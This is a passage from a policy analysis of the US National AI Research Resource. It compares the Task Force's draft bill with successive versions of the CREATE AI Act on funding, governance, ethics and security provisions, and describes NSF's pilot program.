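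Representative Scott Franklin asked how Congress could tell whether $2.6 billion was the right amount. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, the former Task Force co-chair who had moved to NSF, answered that the signs of success would be the number of underserved researchers the pilot reached and the variety of their projects. Those are sensible measures of the pilot, but they do not show whether the full program needs $1 billion or $5 billion. A year earlier, Wald had told Stanford HAI that the sum was hard to judge without the government's scoring methods and a range of scenarios for factors such as how many researchers would sign up.

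The budget would look even smaller if federal AI research grew as much as some have proposed. In 2021 NSCAI urged the government to raise non-defense AI research spending to $32 billion a year by 2026, according to the American Institute of Physics. Arati Prabhakar, then the White House science adviser, later endorsed both that figure and $2.6 billion for the NAIRR, FedScoop reported. At the Task Force's ratio of $169 million of computing for each $1 billion of research, $32 billion of research would need about $5.4 billion of computing every year, roughly twice the NAIRR's entire six-year budget.

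## How much of the plan survives in the CREATE AI Act and at the National Science Foundation?

An appendix to the NAIRR Task Force's final report contains a draft bill that would have created the NAIRR in law and authorized $440 million a year for it. Six months later, members of Congress introduced their own version, the CREATE AI Act, which kept most of the structure but did not authorize the money. The 2026 versions of the bill drop most of the structure too. Meanwhile, NSF has been running a smaller NAIRR without such a law.

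### The Task Force's own bill

The draft gave the NSF director 12 months from enactment to establish the NAIRR. It followed the plan's structure closely, from the Steering Committee down to the four advisory bodies. The Operating Entity could charge fees but had to offer a free tier, whose size would depend on funding and demand. It also had to update the public list of projects at least every three months.

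The draft would have authorized $440 million a year for fiscal years 2023 to 2028, or $2.64 billion in total. This was $10 million less than the total in the plan's table because the draft left out the extra cost of setting up in the first year. Fiscal year 2023 had begun almost four months before the Task Force released its report. The plan had split the money between the host and the agencies that funded resource providers, but the draft gave a single sum, so Congress would have had to decide the split later, when it appropriated the money.

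### What Congress kept and cut

Every version of the CREATE AI Act makes NSF the host. Eligibility has also barely changed. It covers people at American universities, nonprofits, federal agencies and federally funded research centers, and at small businesses that have received federal money. Most of the rest of the plan has changed, as the table shows. The last column is a substitute, a text that a committee adopts in place of the bill as introduced.

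| | Task Force draft (January 2023) | First CREATE AI Act (July 2023) | H.R. 2385 (March 2025) | S. 4441 (April 2026) | House substitute (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Within 12 months | Within a year | Within a year | Within a year | Only if NSF finds the pilot successful; no deadline |
| Purpose | Innovation, diversity, capacity, trustworthy AI | Safe and trustworthy AI research, wider access, capacity, testing of AI systems | Innovation, wider access, capacity, testing of AI systems | AI research, workforce skills | AI research, workforce skills, capacity |
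| Steering body | Agencies, chaired by the National AI Initiative Office | Agencies, chaired by the OSTP director | Same as 2023 | None | None; NSF coordinates with an existing interagency committee |
| Program office at NSF | Yes | Yes, with at least three full-time staff | Same as 2023 | Yes | None |
| Outside operator | Required | Required | Required | Optional | Optional |
| Advisory bodies | Four, each with a set role | Required, but number and roles left open | Same as 2023 | One, for NSF's whole cyberinfrastructure office | None |
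| Ethics and rights | Ethics, privacy, civil rights, safety | Ethics, privacy, civil rights, safety | Ethics, privacy, safety | None | Ethics, privacy, civil rights, safety |
| Sum authorized | $440 million a year | None | None | None | None |

### No version names a sum

The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2024) prints the original bill beside the text a Senate committee substituted for it, and neither version specifies a dollar amount. Congress can still appropriate money for a program whose authorization names no amount, but supporters then have no agreed figure to hold Congress to.

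The Computing Research Association, which represents academic and industrial computing researchers, attributed the omission of a funding amount to the tight budgets of 2025 (*CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced*, 2025). That cannot be the whole explanation, because the sponsors had already left out an amount in 2023.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) added a section on funding that would let the NAIRR accept "donations of cash, services, and personal property from the private sector". CRA says the section also covers donations from federal agencies, but the text mentions only the private sector. The 2023 bill already allowed in-kind contributions from agencies and others, so the main change was to allow cash donations.

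The sponsors said that donations would let the NAIRR have its effect "without requiring a massive new federal expenditure". This worried CRA, which argued that if Congress did not appropriate money, NSF would have to take the NAIRR's costs out of its other programs, and private donations were unlikely to make up the difference. It also asked whether it would be prudent to run the NAIRR without federal support. Neither of the 2026 texts has the section on cash donations, but both allow in-kind contributions and let NSF keep any fees it charges.

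### From many agencies to one

The Task Force meant the steering body to keep the NAIRR from becoming one agency's program. The first CREATE AI Act kept it as a subcommittee of the government's existing AI committee and put the director of OSTP in charge. In 2024, the Senate committee removed the subcommittee and gave its main powers to the office at NSF. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 5077* (2024) kept the subcommittee but gave it three co-chairs: OSTP, NSF, and another agency that would change each year.

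By 2026 neither chamber's bill had a steering body. The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026), known as S. 4441, would have an office within NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure write the budget and policies and hand tasks to outside organizations only "as needed". The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) would let other agencies contribute computing or money "as practicable and appropriate". Both bills are simpler than the Task Force's design and avoid making an operator answer to several overseers. But the Task Force expected other agencies to pay for much of the computing, and neither bill gives them a reason to do so.

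The House substitute also requires NSF to establish the NAIRR only if NSF's director determines that the pilot was successful. It neither defines success nor sets a date for the decision, so a director who did not want the program could block it by never deciding. The House committee had used the same condition in 2024. The Senate bill has no such condition and gives NSF one year to establish the NAIRR.

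In the first CREATE AI Act, Congress also dropped the Task Force's requirement for a large supercomputer. It asked instead for a mix of computing resources, including commercial clouds, and for access to AI models through a programming interface, which lets researchers use a model without running it themselves. The 2026 texts require computing resources but do not specify the mix.

### Ethics, diversity and safety

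The U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATE AI Act of 2023* gave the NAIRR the job of advancing "safe, reliable, and trustworthy" AI research and widening access for groups underrepresented in science and technology. The 2025 bill removed both phrases. It also removed civil rights and civil liberties from the rules for reviewing projects, although the heading above them still includes those words. Its findings still state that a lack of computing and data has led to "insufficient diversity" among AI researchers.

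On safety, though, H.R. 2385 went further than the Task Force. NSF would have had to give "a significant percentage" of each year's computing to projects mainly about privacy, ethics, safety, security or the trustworthiness of AI, and to favor such projects when demand exceeded supply. The requirement was loose, because the bill did not set the percentage and also counted projects on other topics in the public interest. The Task Force's draft has no similar requirement, and both 2026 texts omit the one in H.R. 2385.

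The Senate bill, S. 4441, has no ethics or safety provisions, although its sponsors announced in *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (Office of Sen. Todd Young, 2026) that it would "focus on improving the safety, reliability, and trustworthiness of AI". None of those three words appears in the bill. A NAIRR might well support safety research, but the bill leaves that decision to NSF.

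The House substitute restores civil rights provisions, but they are weaker than those in the Task Force's draft. NSF would have to review the NAIRR's resources, such as data sets, for ethical and civil rights problems, and any operator would have to train new users in these issues. But the substitute does not require anyone to review the users' own projects. NSF would have to set its ethics policies "pursuant to section 5603", which covers only eligibility, open-source software, fees and research security.

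### New security limits

The Task Force's draft treated security mainly as protecting the computers. The later bills, H.R. 2385 and S. 4441, also limit who may use them by barring people who work for or act on behalf of governments that defense law lists as foreign adversaries.

The House substitute applies its limit to institutions instead. An eligible institution "may not operate within a foreign country of concern", a category that includes China. Read literally, this could exclude everyone at an American university with a campus there, including researchers with no connection to the campus. The Senate's rule is more precise because it applies to individuals. The House substitute also requires the NAIRR's staff to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents, which could be difficult for a university operator that employs engineers on work visas.

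### Three years in Congress

Senators Martin Heinrich, Todd Young, Cory Booker and Mike Rounds introduced the first CREATE AI Act on July 27, 2023, and Representative Anna Eshoo introduced its House companion the next day. The Senate commerce committee approved the bill on July 31, 2024, according to AIP's legislative tracker, *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence*. The House science committee approved its own version by voice vote on September 11, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee*. Neither bill became law before that Congress ended in January 2025, so the sponsors had to reintroduce them.

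Representatives Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer introduced H.R. 2385 in March 2025. The four senators followed with S. 4441 on April 29, 2026. On June 25 the House Science Committee approved H.R. 2385 by 29 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *US HB2385*, after adopting Obernolte's substitute and an amendment from Representative Valerie Foushee to make the NAIRR's resources work together. The committee described the substitute as making "conforming and technical changes". That understates the changes, which remove the steering body, the program office, the deadline and the priority for safety research.

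In early September 2026, LegiScan listed no action on H.R. 2385 after the June vote, and AIP lists none on the Senate bill after its introduction. H.R. 2385 has 35 sponsors, 26 Democrats and nine Republicans. CRA expected the bill to need to be included in a larger package, which is how Congress created the Task Force. Representative Ted Lieu's broader AI bill, which his office has published, has a section on the NAIRR and could be one such package.

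Supporters' main argument is about access. The Office of Sen. Martin Heinrich's *CREATE AI Act Fact Sheet* says that NSF received $700 million for AI research in fiscal year 2023, much less than companies were spending, and that the NAIRR would let a wider range of researchers take part. OpenAI, Google and IBM endorsed the 2023 House bill, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 5077, the Create AI Act* (2023). The endorsements listed for 2026 come from an engineers' association, a nonprofit and a technology trade group.

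Open opposition is hard to find. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, raised concerns in its paper *CREATE AI Act of 2023* that agencies would have overlapping responsibility for funding and oversight, and that the NAIRR might have to meet diversity requirements. Both concerns would apply much less to the 2026 bills. The unanimous committee vote shows that the idea has support in both parties, but the bill commits no money and lets NSF decide whether to go ahead.

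### What NSF built without the law

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI directed NSF to launch a pilot, and NSF did so in January 2024. Ten other federal agencies joined, along with 25 companies, nonprofits and other partners. This was close to the optional pilot in the Task Force's plan, since it relied on computers that already existed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the pilot continued. That July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a "lean and sustainable" way of operating the NAIRR. (The House substitute still identifies the pilot by the number of the revoked order.)

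The first 35 projects received computing time in May 2024, and by 2025 the pilot had supported several hundred. Companies supplied much of what it offered. Nvidia pledged $30 million worth of computing and software, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. Together, the two pledges would cover about six weeks at the $440 million a year that the Task Force wanted, which supports CRA's doubt that donations could replace appropriations. The NAIRR was also supposed to reduce these companies' control over AI research.

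In September 2026 NSF announced an operations center for the NAIRR, run by the University of California, San Diego, and the University of Texas at Austin. The center is the closest match so far to the plan's Operating Entity. Under the Task Force's timetable, agencies would have chosen the operator by January 2024, more than two and a half years earlier. Both 2026 bills would allow the arrangement, although the House bill's rule on staff might force the universities to change whom they employ.

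Two Task Force members came from these universities, Michael Norman from San Diego and Dan Stanzione from Austin. Both universities have run large supercomputers for NSF for many years, so they would have been obvious candidates no matter who sat on the Task Force.

Agencies play a different part in the pilot than the plan intended. They have contributed computing, data and staff time, but no statute gives them joint control over the budget or the choice of operator. NSF leads, and the other agencies help as far as their own budgets and priorities allow.

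NSF followed the plan's division into open and secure zones for handling sensitive data. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy have led the pilot's secure side, for research that needs protected data. The Task Force's more ambitious idea, large-scale AI research on the confidential records of federal statistical agencies, appeared in H.R. 2385 only as an option to explore. It does not appear in either 2026 text.

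The pilot falls furthest short of the plan in capacity and money. It has had no funding close to the plan's $750 million rounds. It has mostly shared time on machines that agencies had bought for other programs, along with resources donated by companies. Marketplace reported $140 million for the pilot. Even if NSF and its partners had spent all of that in a single year, it would have been less than a third of the plan's annual budget.
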